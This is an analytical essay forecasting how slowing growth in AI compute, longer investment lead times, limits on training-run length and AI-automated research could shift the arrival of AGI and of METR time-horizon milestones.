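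### Why investors build in steps

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that compute growth will slow gradually because nobody knows how much to invest in AI. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, puts the best investment today at $25 trillion, a result Edelman and Ho call dubious. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, cost nearly $10 billion. A thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion, and investors would lose most of it if they had misjudged the returns. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

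Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time. After each step, the developer releases products, and investors look at the revenue before paying for the next step. In a 2025 podcast, Edelman and Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, discussed a rule of thumb that a field attracts about ten times its revenue in investment each year. The rule has held up so far. Frontier AI companies take in around $100 billion a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that investment in AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

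If investors wait for each tenfold increase in compute to pay off before they fund the next, growth depends on lead time, the time from deciding to build computing capacity to using it. A tenfold increase every two years is growth of 3.2x a year. If each increase takes three years, growth is 2.2x a year, and if it takes four and a half years, growth is 1.7x.

Edelman and Ho estimated how lead time rises with the amount a company invests in compute. A "fab" is a chip factory.

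| What the investment requires | Size of investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

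A developer can rent a thousand chips from a cloud provider within days. Buying tens of thousands takes longer. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to one cluster. A chipmaker upgrading a fab must wait 12 to 18 months for ASML's machines and then install them. A new fab in the United States has typically taken about two and a half years to build, and permits and preparation can add several more years.

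From these estimates Edelman and Ho concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. The table roughly supports this. A straight line fitted to the midpoints of the ranges, leaving out rented chips, rises 1.15 years per tenfold increase, but only 0.8 years if the new fab is also left out. The rule therefore depends on the fab row, which has the least evidence because no AI company had invested on that scale when they wrote.

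Construction records since then suggest that the data centre estimates were about right or slightly too long. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports build times from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the huge sites Epoch AI tracks. OpenAI's $32 billion site at Abilene, Texas, takes around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects that it will hold the record for computing power in January 2028.

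These build times leave out part of the lead time. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show workers clearing land. Edelman and Ho count from when a developer plans a new model to when it reaches users, so they also include planning, financing and training.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

Edelman and Ho applied their rule to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. They estimated that this amount was growing 2.2x a year, based on the rise in OpenAI's spending from about $6 billion to $13 billion between mid-2024 and mid-2025. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. They wrote that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

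A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.82 orders of magnitude. At 2.2x growth a year, that increase takes 5.3 years. Starting from mid-2025, the trillion-dollar cluster therefore arrives in late 2030.

The second date is harder to reproduce. The simplest method adds one year to the arrival date for each tenfold step, or 1.8 years in total, which gives August 2032. In the podcast, Edelman described a stronger effect, in which each step takes a year longer than the one before. A step takes 2.9 years at the old pace, so the next would take 3.9 years and the one after it 4.9. The cluster would then arrive in mid-2033, still well before 2035.

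Near the end of the essay, Edelman and Ho allow that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase, although everywhere else they use about a year.

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Arrival if the delay is added once | Arrival if each step takes longer than the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | June 2031 | September 2031 |
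| 8 months | January 2032 | August 2032 |
| 12 months | August 2032 | June 2033 |

To push the cluster even to the start of 2035, a delay of nearly five years, each tenfold increase would have to add about 1.6 years under the stronger effect. Counting the whole lead time for a trillion-dollar cluster, which is about five years if the table's trend continues, would give a delay that long. But it would overstate the delay, because the clusters behind the 2.2x trend had lead times too, and only the increase in lead time can slow the trend. The stated inputs support a delay of between half a year and two and a half years.

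Longer lead times also imply a mild slowdown. Under the stronger effect, where each tenfold increase in spending adds a full year of lead time, growth in spending falls from 2.2x a year to 1.8x during the first such increase and 1.6x during the second. Chips also improve, by 1.49x a year for the same money on Epoch AI's measurement. Compute would therefore grow 3.3x a year at first, then 2.7x, and still 2.4x in 2033. Todd's illustration has compute growing 1.5x a year after 2030. Lead times alone don't slow growth nearly that much, so growth of 1.5x would also require investors to run short of money or become less willing to spend it.

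### How long a training run can last

Training compute would face another limit even if data centres kept growing at the same rate. A run's compute is the computing power of its chips multiplied by the time they spend on it. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because rivals who start later have better chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit at 14 to 15 months.

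The limit comes from a trade-off. A developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and has to choose when to buy chips and start. Each month of waiting is a month lost from the run, but the remaining months do more work. If better chips and methods together multiply the work done per dollar by G each year, the best length for the run, in years, is

1 / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI takes algorithmic efficiency to improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, so G is 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. If runs kept lengthening at 1.4x a year, they would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

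Competition may stop developers from lengthening training runs before other limits do. After pretraining, developers need months more work to make a model useful to customers, and Edelman thought three to six months was a reasonable length for a run. She said the longest runs up to 2025 had taken a few months.

In the podcast, Sevilla and Edelman started from training compute growing 5x a year, and Edelman said growth would be between 2.5x and 3x without longer runs. The measured growth in run length, 1.4x a year, explains a fall only to about 3.6x. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates growth of 3.2x a year at a fixed run length, but it also estimates that the computing power behind frontier runs grows only 2.4x a year. Edelman's range lies between those two figures, and the data are too sparse to choose between them.

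Effective compute growth would slow less than training compute growth. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving 3x a year, a drop in training compute growth from 5x a year to between 2.5x and 3x slows the growth of effective compute by a fifth to a quarter on a log scale.

Developers can postpone the slowdown by using a larger share of their chips for a single run. xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000, so a run on the whole cluster could have been 1.25 to 2.5 times larger. To keep training compute growing 5x a year instead of 3x, a developer needs an extra 1.67x every year, so the spare chips would last between five months and a little under two years. Edelman thought developers could sustain 5x growth this way for at least a couple of years but probably wouldn't try.

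Sevilla and Edelman nevertheless expected someone to complete a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, about a thousand times larger than the runs of the time, by the end of the decade. Five years of growth at 3x a year would multiply compute by only 243. Two years at 5x and three at 3x would multiply it by 675, which is close, but that depends on the push that Edelman doubted would happen.

A company can also grow by using a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's stock. Continuing to grow 4x a year would require total investment to more than double annually, starting from roughly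 $1 trillion.

Training compute can keep growing for a few years after the underlying hardware stops growing, but each way of doing this uses up a reserve. If developers use these reserves in the late 2020s, growth will stay high until 2030 and then fall more steeply. If they don't, growth will taper from now on.

### Can developers build faster?

Edelman and Ho raised several objections to their own argument. The best known is that xAI built Colossus in 122 days, when similar projects usually took a year or two. However, the site was a former Electrolux factory, according to an investor presentation by BOND, so xAI did not have to construct a building. Its successor, Colossus 2, is a better test because it is much larger. xAI aimed to reach gigawatt scale in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, about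 16 months after its first entry in Epoch AI's records. That is slower than the target but much faster than the two to three years in the table.

Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record for computing power at a single site had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024. He expected no site to clearly surpass Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when the record would return to the trend. Hyperion is projected to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about four months behind the trend. With more than a year between records, the trend is a rough guide, but longer lead times have not slowed growth much at this scale.

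Fabs are harder to speed up. Edelman and Ho suggested that companies could apply for permits before they have the funding. If that cut a new fab's lead time from four and a half years to about three, the line through their estimates would rise by nine months per tenfold increase instead of 14. A chipmaker would still need to believe years in advance that the demand will be there. In the podcast, Edelman described investors who project current growth only a year or two forward. On such projections, the industry doesn't yet need many new fabs, so the longest lead times would start only once it does.

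A state-backed programme would shorten the wait between investments more than it would shorten construction. Lead times slow growth mainly because investors wait for one project to pay off before funding the next. A government that wanted AGI for strategic reasons could pay for the next data centre before the last one had earned anything, and could finance fabs that no company would risk building. Edelman and Ho thought enough money and political will might shorten construction too, but they found little evidence on how much time extra spending saves.

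Private companies can also start the next scale-up before the previous one pays off. If a developer orders each year's capacity three years in advance, its clusters still grow from year to year as fast as its orders do. The delay slows growth only while it is getting longer. Companies already overlap their projects to some extent. Epoch AI reports that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with both Amazon and Google, to be delivered over several years. Anthropic made these commitments without knowing what it would earn. However, its revenue was growing very quickly at the time, and investors may be less willing to commit early if revenue disappoints.

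The limit on run length may loosen if chips and algorithms improve more slowly, because longer training runs would then be worthwhile. If algorithmic efficiency improved only 1.5x a year, the formula would give a best length of 17 months instead of 8.6. Developers could then double their training compute once by running twice as long, while other sources of compute growth weakened.

Forecasters have also predicted a slowdown too early before. When GPT-3, released in 2020, was still among the largest models, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the slowdown "may have already begun", partly because training was expensive and AI chips were scarce. Grok 4 has since used more than a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3. Both reasons were sound, but investors were willing to spend far more than before.

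### A gentler fall without a deadline

If compute growth tapers, it is still faster in the 2020s than in the 2030s. A forecaster who is very unsure how much effective compute AGI takes would therefore still consider it more likely in an average year of this decade than in an average year of the next. But the hazard rate declines gradually, as in the earlier example, so the forecaster has little reason to treat 2032 very differently from 2029.

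Slowing compute growth to 2.4x a year, the rate that lead times allow on the calculation above, would delay Sevilla's forecast by about a year. Asked when AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people, Sevilla gave 2034 as the most likely year and Edelman gave 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla reasoned that a 2030 model would still lack some abilities, and that closing the gap might take another hundredfold increase in compute by 2034. That requires growth of 3.2x a year, with no slowdown. At 2.4x a year, compute would grow 33-fold in those four years, and the hundredfold model would arrive in 2035. Sevilla put his median perhaps a decade later than his most likely year, because he saw more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up.

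Growth in AI compute would drop sharply only if investors stopped increasing their spending, and even then compute would keep growing. If the world's stock of AI compute has tripled in a year, two thirds of it is new. If investors then spend the same amount every year, chips improve 1.3x a year for the same money, and the old chips keep running, the stock grows 1.9x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third, and its growth gradually approaches 1.3x a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth falls by more than two fifths in the first year and more gradually after that. If investors instead halved their spending and held it there, the stock would still grow 1.4x in the first year, provided that companies could afford to keep all their chips running.

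## The objection that AGI does not depend on compute in this way

The argument depends on the chance of AGI falling when compute growth stalls or tapers. Some forecasters accept that growth will slow but doubt that the chance must fall with it. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, thinks AGI depends on AI spreading through the whole economy, which he expects to take decades. Others think AGI requires an idea that researchers could have in any year, or that AI systems will take over the research and keep progress going on existing hardware.

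### Erdil's case for a slow spread

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median forecast of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, a milestone close to AGI. He gave a 30% chance of reaching it within ten years.

Erdil extrapolated revenue, which he trusted more than benchmarks. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home, and he put the world figure at roughly $20 trillion. He then estimated when Nvidia's revenue, which he used as a measure of the AI industry, would reach that sum. If it grew exponentially, it would take seven to eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by a steady amount of about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil's own forecast lies in between and has the growth rate falling about 30% each time revenue doubles.

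That assumption accounts for most of his long timeline. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. At a constant growth rate, all seven take seven years. If the growth rate falls 30% with each doubling, the last one takes eight and a half years and all seven take 26. His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

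Revenue growth at the frontier AI companies has not yet slowed in this way. According to 80,000 Hours, their revenue was still more than tripling each year in October 2026. But Erdil measured Nvidia's revenue, and he said in April 2025 that its growth rate was already falling. The year and a half since then is also a small part of the two decades he was forecasting.

Erdil's probabilities of 30% for the first ten years and 20% for the next ten imply average hazard rates of 3.5% and 3.3% a year, so neither decade stands out much. He expects AI to speed up its own development mainly by automating much of the economy, which would then produce more chips, data and money to invest. That can't happen until automation is already widespread. His hazard rate could therefore rise in the 2030s or 2040s, which would produce the late second peak that doesn't follow from the four premises.

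Erdil also expects AI workers to need a lot of computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the research tasks that OpenAI's Deep Research performs. He infers that the advantage shrinks as AI takes on work that human brains do well. He suggests that AI will become more important to the economy than human work around the time the world's AI chips match the computing power of all human brains, about 10²⁵ FLOP per second.

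The best reply to Erdil is that this requirement is also a compute requirement. It applies to the world's compute stock instead of the largest training run, and the stock is growing fastest now. Epoch AI's January 2026 count of 15 million H100-equivalents comes to about 1.5×10²² FLOP per second. If the stock kept tripling every year, it would reach 10²⁵ around the end of 2031. If growth fell to 1.5x a year after 2030, it would get there in mid-2033. But the chips would cost about $10 trillion even at 2031 prices, so funding would probably run short before the stock got that large.

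Erdil disagrees mostly about how far away AGI is. He thinks it needs more compute, deployment and data than the world will have by 2030, which makes AGI unlikely by then and likely much later. That view is compatible with the claim that a year of fast compute growth brings AGI closer than a year of slow growth does.

### Waiting for a new idea

Patel's doubt about learning on the job becomes a more basic objection if no amount of scaling would give AI that ability. Bouchard (2025) takes this view in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top level of the video game StarCraft II, while a human professional needs 23 years by a deliberately generous count. In many jobs, such as psychotherapy, AI could never get thousands of times more practice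 than a person, because hardly any recordings of the work exist.

Bouchard also wrote that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea, which is out of date. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that AI agents have advanced the state of the art on some optimisation problems. The point about slow learning is harder to answer, because success on problems with checkable answers doesn't show that a system can learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples.

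In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Letting the model think for 100 times longer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half as large, so matching a 100-fold increase in thinking time takes about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

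Ord then compared this with pretraining, which grew about 100-fold from one GPT generation to the next. Earlier estimates suggested that a model would need about 1,000 times more thinking time to get the same benefit as that growth. The slope for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so the same benefit would take about a million times more of it. Developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning by about that much while at most doubling the total training cost, because they began with so little. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by nearly a million.

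Ord concluded that the result "lengthens timelines". Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Ord's million-fold figure is a rough guess, because he had to work from charts without numbers on the compute axis, mostly for one kind of test. The arithmetic about cost is more reliable. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of a training budget, using ten times as much makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive.

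In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord guessed that the boost AI progress gets from scaling would roughly halve, with appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. He thought new ways to use compute might keep replacing old ones, but saw no guarantee that they would arrive in time.

One crude way to apply Ord's guess is to count each OOM of compute as half an OOM of effective compute. Growth in effective compute until 2030 then falls from 1.08 OOMs a year to 0.78, and the forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over 12 OOMs gives AGI a 26% chance before 2031 instead of 36%. Her yearly probability still falls by two thirds when growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency slows to 1.5x a year each.

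The drop depends more on another of Ord's conclusions, that researchers will matter more as scaling matters less. If AGI requires a new idea, the hazard rate depends on how many people are looking for it, how good they are, and whether the search gets harder. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every year until the end of 2030 and then stays level. If every researcher has the same chance of finding the idea each year, the hazard rate rises until 2030 and then stays at its peak.

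The result is different if a trial is a 1% increase in all the research done so far, as Davidson defines it. Each year before the slowdown then contains about 70 trials.

| Year | Trials |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 70 |
| 2031 | 41 |
| 2032 | 29 |
| 2033 | 22 |
| 2035 | 15 |

Historical evidence supports the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite work showing that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. But searching for one missing idea may be different from steadily improving a known technology. Even in the second version, the hazard rate takes about two years to halve after staff numbers stop growing.

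### Do ideas need compute?

The main reply to the objection from new ideas is that researchers need compute for their experiments, which is also the reasoning behind premise 4. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments used the rest. Erdil similarly argues against rapid progress through software alone, because he thinks the most important innovations take a lot of compute to discover and often work only in large models.

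Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others that supports this. In pretraining, algorithmic efficiency improved about 2.5x a year at the largest scales but only 1.5x at small ones. To show why this could matter, they describe an extreme case in which a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 1,000 as well brings capability to a million. In such a world, progress on fixed hardware would soon stop, however good the researchers were.

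The methods researchers have found may suit large models only because compute kept growing. With fixed compute, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do. Nobody has tested this at a frontier company, since none has had to work for years with fixed compute.

Another test is whether extra researchers can make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well the two substitute for each other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* relies on an equation for this substitution, but the evidence for any such equation is weak.

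If ideas do depend on experiments, the hazard rate should fall after 2030, though probably less than compute growth does. Companies would keep the chips they had built and could run as many experiments of a given size as before. But without the yearly increase in compute, they would lose the chance to try methods at scales nobody had reached.

### AI that does the research

Progress in AI might also stop being limited by the number of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which AI systems speed up progress in AI with no growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. This is stricter than the situation expected after 2030, when those inputs would still grow, but slowly.

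In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates on its own if

a × b × c > 1

Here *a* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually brings. The authors set it at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The term *c*, about 6.5, is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, when algorithmic efficiency multiplies by 2.7. The remaining term, *b*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra index point. It must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

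If b is 15%, a 1% gain in algorithms makes AI capable enough to produce about another 1%, and the process sustains itself. If b is 9%, the 1% gain produces only about 0.6%, and each later gain is smaller until the effect dies away. In that case, AI would soften a slowdown but not prevent it.

The paper estimates that b has been about 9% at most since early 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the company's first coding agent. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% a point. Reaching the threshold over the same distance would take about a twelvefold gain. The paper says even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would be 2% to 4% a point.

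The threshold is just as uncertain. It falls if algorithmic efficiency is improving faster than the authors assume, because the same research effort is then producing more. They list several estimates of that rate, and putting four of them into their formula gives:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Part of training it covers | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | Pretraining at the largest scales | 18% |
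| 3x a year | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5x a year | Whole process | 13% |
| 10x a year | Whole process | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point would be enough with the last estimate, but with the survey's figures it would not be enough in any row. In a METR (2026) note, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Companies' use of AI in research is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents and similar internal work grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much the agents speed up discoveries.

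METR measured discoveries more directly by asking AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that human contributors spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% improvement. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues add that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. However, the agents started from code that people had already improved 78 times, which left few easy gains.

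An acceleration could also be short-lived if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one. Cutting that part to a tenth of its cost lowers the total by 45%, and making it free lowers the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". They also think AI may become very good at improving algorithms without getting better at work that is harder to check, in which case faster progress on benchmarks would not bring AGI.

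*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, Forethought, 2026) adds that progress is limited by the time each round of improvement takes, which ranges from seconds for the software around a model to months for pretraining and decades for a successor to EUV lithography. Unless these times shrink towards zero, progress can become very fast but cannot grow without limit in a finite time. Ord also shows that measuring b, or anything similar, over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the strength of the feedback may change later.

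### A race between automation and slowdown

AGI requires only enough progress to get there from current systems, not an explosion. If compute grows 1.5x a year after 2030, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 8x a year, instead of 3x, to keep effective compute growing at today's 12x. AI would have to produce that speedup while experiments became harder to scale up.

Its chance of doing so depends on how capable it is when the slowdown begins. Cunningham and colleagues expect b to rise as models improve. With their value for c, the index rises about 16 points a year when effective compute grows 12x a year, and about 5 points a year when it grows 2.25x. If b reaches the threshold after another 40 points, counting from the start of 2027, it would do so in mid-2029, before the window closes. If it takes 100 points, b would reach the threshold in 2037, instead of early 2033 with uninterrupted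 growth.

Forecasters disagree widely about how likely AI progress is to speed up. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the compute stock no more than doubled. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. They also quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

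The possibility of automation can make the hazard rate fall more steeply after 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will automate its own research in the late 2020s, and an 80% chance that AGI would then arrive before 2031. Otherwise she expects a hazard rate of 10% a year until the end of 2030. Her total chance of AGI before 2031 is 53%, an average hazard rate of 17% a year. If AGI has not arrived by then, she should cut the chance that automation is under way from 40% to 17%. If she then expects a hazard rate of 10% a year with automation and 3% without it, her overall rate for 2031 is about 4%.

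A forecaster who expects automation to succeed around 2033 would assign a low hazard rate to 2031 and a higher one to 2033. For her, 2030 would be an unreliable end to the window, because AI systems built during the years of fast growth could still complete the automation afterwards.

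## A 2025 model of how slower compute growth delays AI milestones

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated how much later AI milestones would arrive if compute growth slows and automated research does not make up the difference. Each milestone is AI completing software tasks of a given length, such as those that take a person a month. METR has measured AI progress by task length for models going back to 2019.

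### METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people doing software tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more reliably.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. On the revised task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes.

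METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3x a year. It also said that AGI would have an "infinite" horizon, meaning it could do tasks of any length. A horizon that doubles at fixed intervals never becomes infinite, so anyone who uses the trend to date AGI has to choose a finite horizon that seems long enough. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker dated only the milestones, not AGI.

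### From two equations to one proportion

Their model has two equations. One makes the time horizon Y a function of effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × C)

The researchers assume nothing about the function F except that it is smooth. The other equation describes how efficiency improves, and comes from a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

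growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

E is the compute developers spend on experiments. A positive λ means more experiments bring faster progress, and a positive β means each efficiency gain makes the next one harder to find.

The derivation measures all growth on a log scale, so that half of 4x a year is 2x. It runs as follows:

1. The horizon grows by γ × (growth of C + growth of A), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%.
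2. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, efficiency improves faster and faster until A^β catches up. If E^λ grows more slowly, efficiency slows down until the two match. Efficiency therefore settles at a growth rate of λ/β times the growth of E. At current growth rates, half of any gap closes within months.
3. If developers keep splitting their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, g.

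Putting these together gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

If γ and λ/β stay the same, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The researchers infer that γ is constant because OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizon both grew at steady rates between 2018 and 2025. If γ had changed, the horizon's growth would have sped up or slowed down.

The paper's figures for γ and λ/β are 0.454 and 0.95, so the horizon's exponential growth rate is 0.885 times that of compute. If compute grows 4x a year, the horizon grows 3.4x and doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's figure of seven months. If compute grows 2x a year, the horizon grows 1.85x and doubles every 13.6 months.

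Two steady trends cannot show which one drives the other, or whether something else drives both. OpenAI's staff and revenue, for example, also grew by large factors over those years. The claim that horizon growth would slow in proportion to compute growth therefore rests mostly on the model's equations. The most important is the equation for efficiency, which turns premise 4 into an exact rule that algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as compute growth.

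### The assumption about researchers

The efficiency equation has no term for researchers, whether human or AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that experiments are always the bottleneck, so extra researchers would add nothing without more compute to test their ideas. This assumption rules out a self-sustaining acceleration, which they call a software-only singularity. They say their forecasts hold only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does.

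An appendix adds human researchers to the equation and gives them about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result changes little because the appendix assumes OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6x a year, which contributes much less than the growth of compute.

AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than human staff. By the appendix's figures, if compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, the research workforce would have to grow almost 7x a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company could hire people at that rate, so the forecast depends on AI systems not adding research labor that quickly.

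### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on log scales. The researchers tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

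They fitted lines with a single shared slope to 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. The R² was 0.906, where 1 would mean that every group of points lay exactly on a line with that slope. The horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its number of parameters.

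To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same prediction error with an efficient mix of data and parameters. This raised R² to 0.949. The slope of 0.454 means ten times as much compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker do not consider this test decisive because it covers only two families and some levelling remained. It also concerns only the first equation and provides no evidence that algorithmic progress slows when experiments do. From the same slope, they estimate that efficiency has improved about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2x to 37x. If efficiency kept improving at that rate while compute growth fell from 4x to 2x, horizon growth would fall by about a quarter instead of half.

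### The projected delays

For future compute, the researchers used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then much more slowly. After 2030, they assumed it would grow at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030.

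| Milestone | Success rate | Delay compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Week-long tasks | 50% | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks | 80% | 7 years |

The delay grows with the length of the task and the required success rate, because models pass the easier milestones while compute is still growing fast. Going from week-long to month-long tasks takes two doublings of task length, or 14 months on the old trend. The delay rises from two years to four between these milestones, so the same step takes about 38 months with slower compute growth, or 19 months per doubling.

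This figure is rough because the delays are in whole years, but it shows how severe the assumed slowdown is. A horizon that doubles every 19 months grows about 1.55x a year. Until 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so compute would also grow about 1.55x a year. Todd and Nesov used almost the same rate for growth after the boom. If a forecaster spread the probability of AGI evenly over doublings of compute, the probability for each year would fall by almost two thirds.

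The delays are much longer if γ declines as models grow. The researchers refitted the Llama and Qwen data with a curve that allows for this, which raised R² to 0.972. With this curve, AI reaches week-long tasks seven years behind the trend instead of two. Each further doubling takes more compute than the last, so more of the required growth happens during the slow period.

### Faster doubling since 2024

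The model starts from a constant doubling time, but the doubling time has since shortened. METR puts it at 131 days since 2023 on the revised task set, compared with 165 days on the old one. The January data gave 89 days for the period since 2024, but in March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months.

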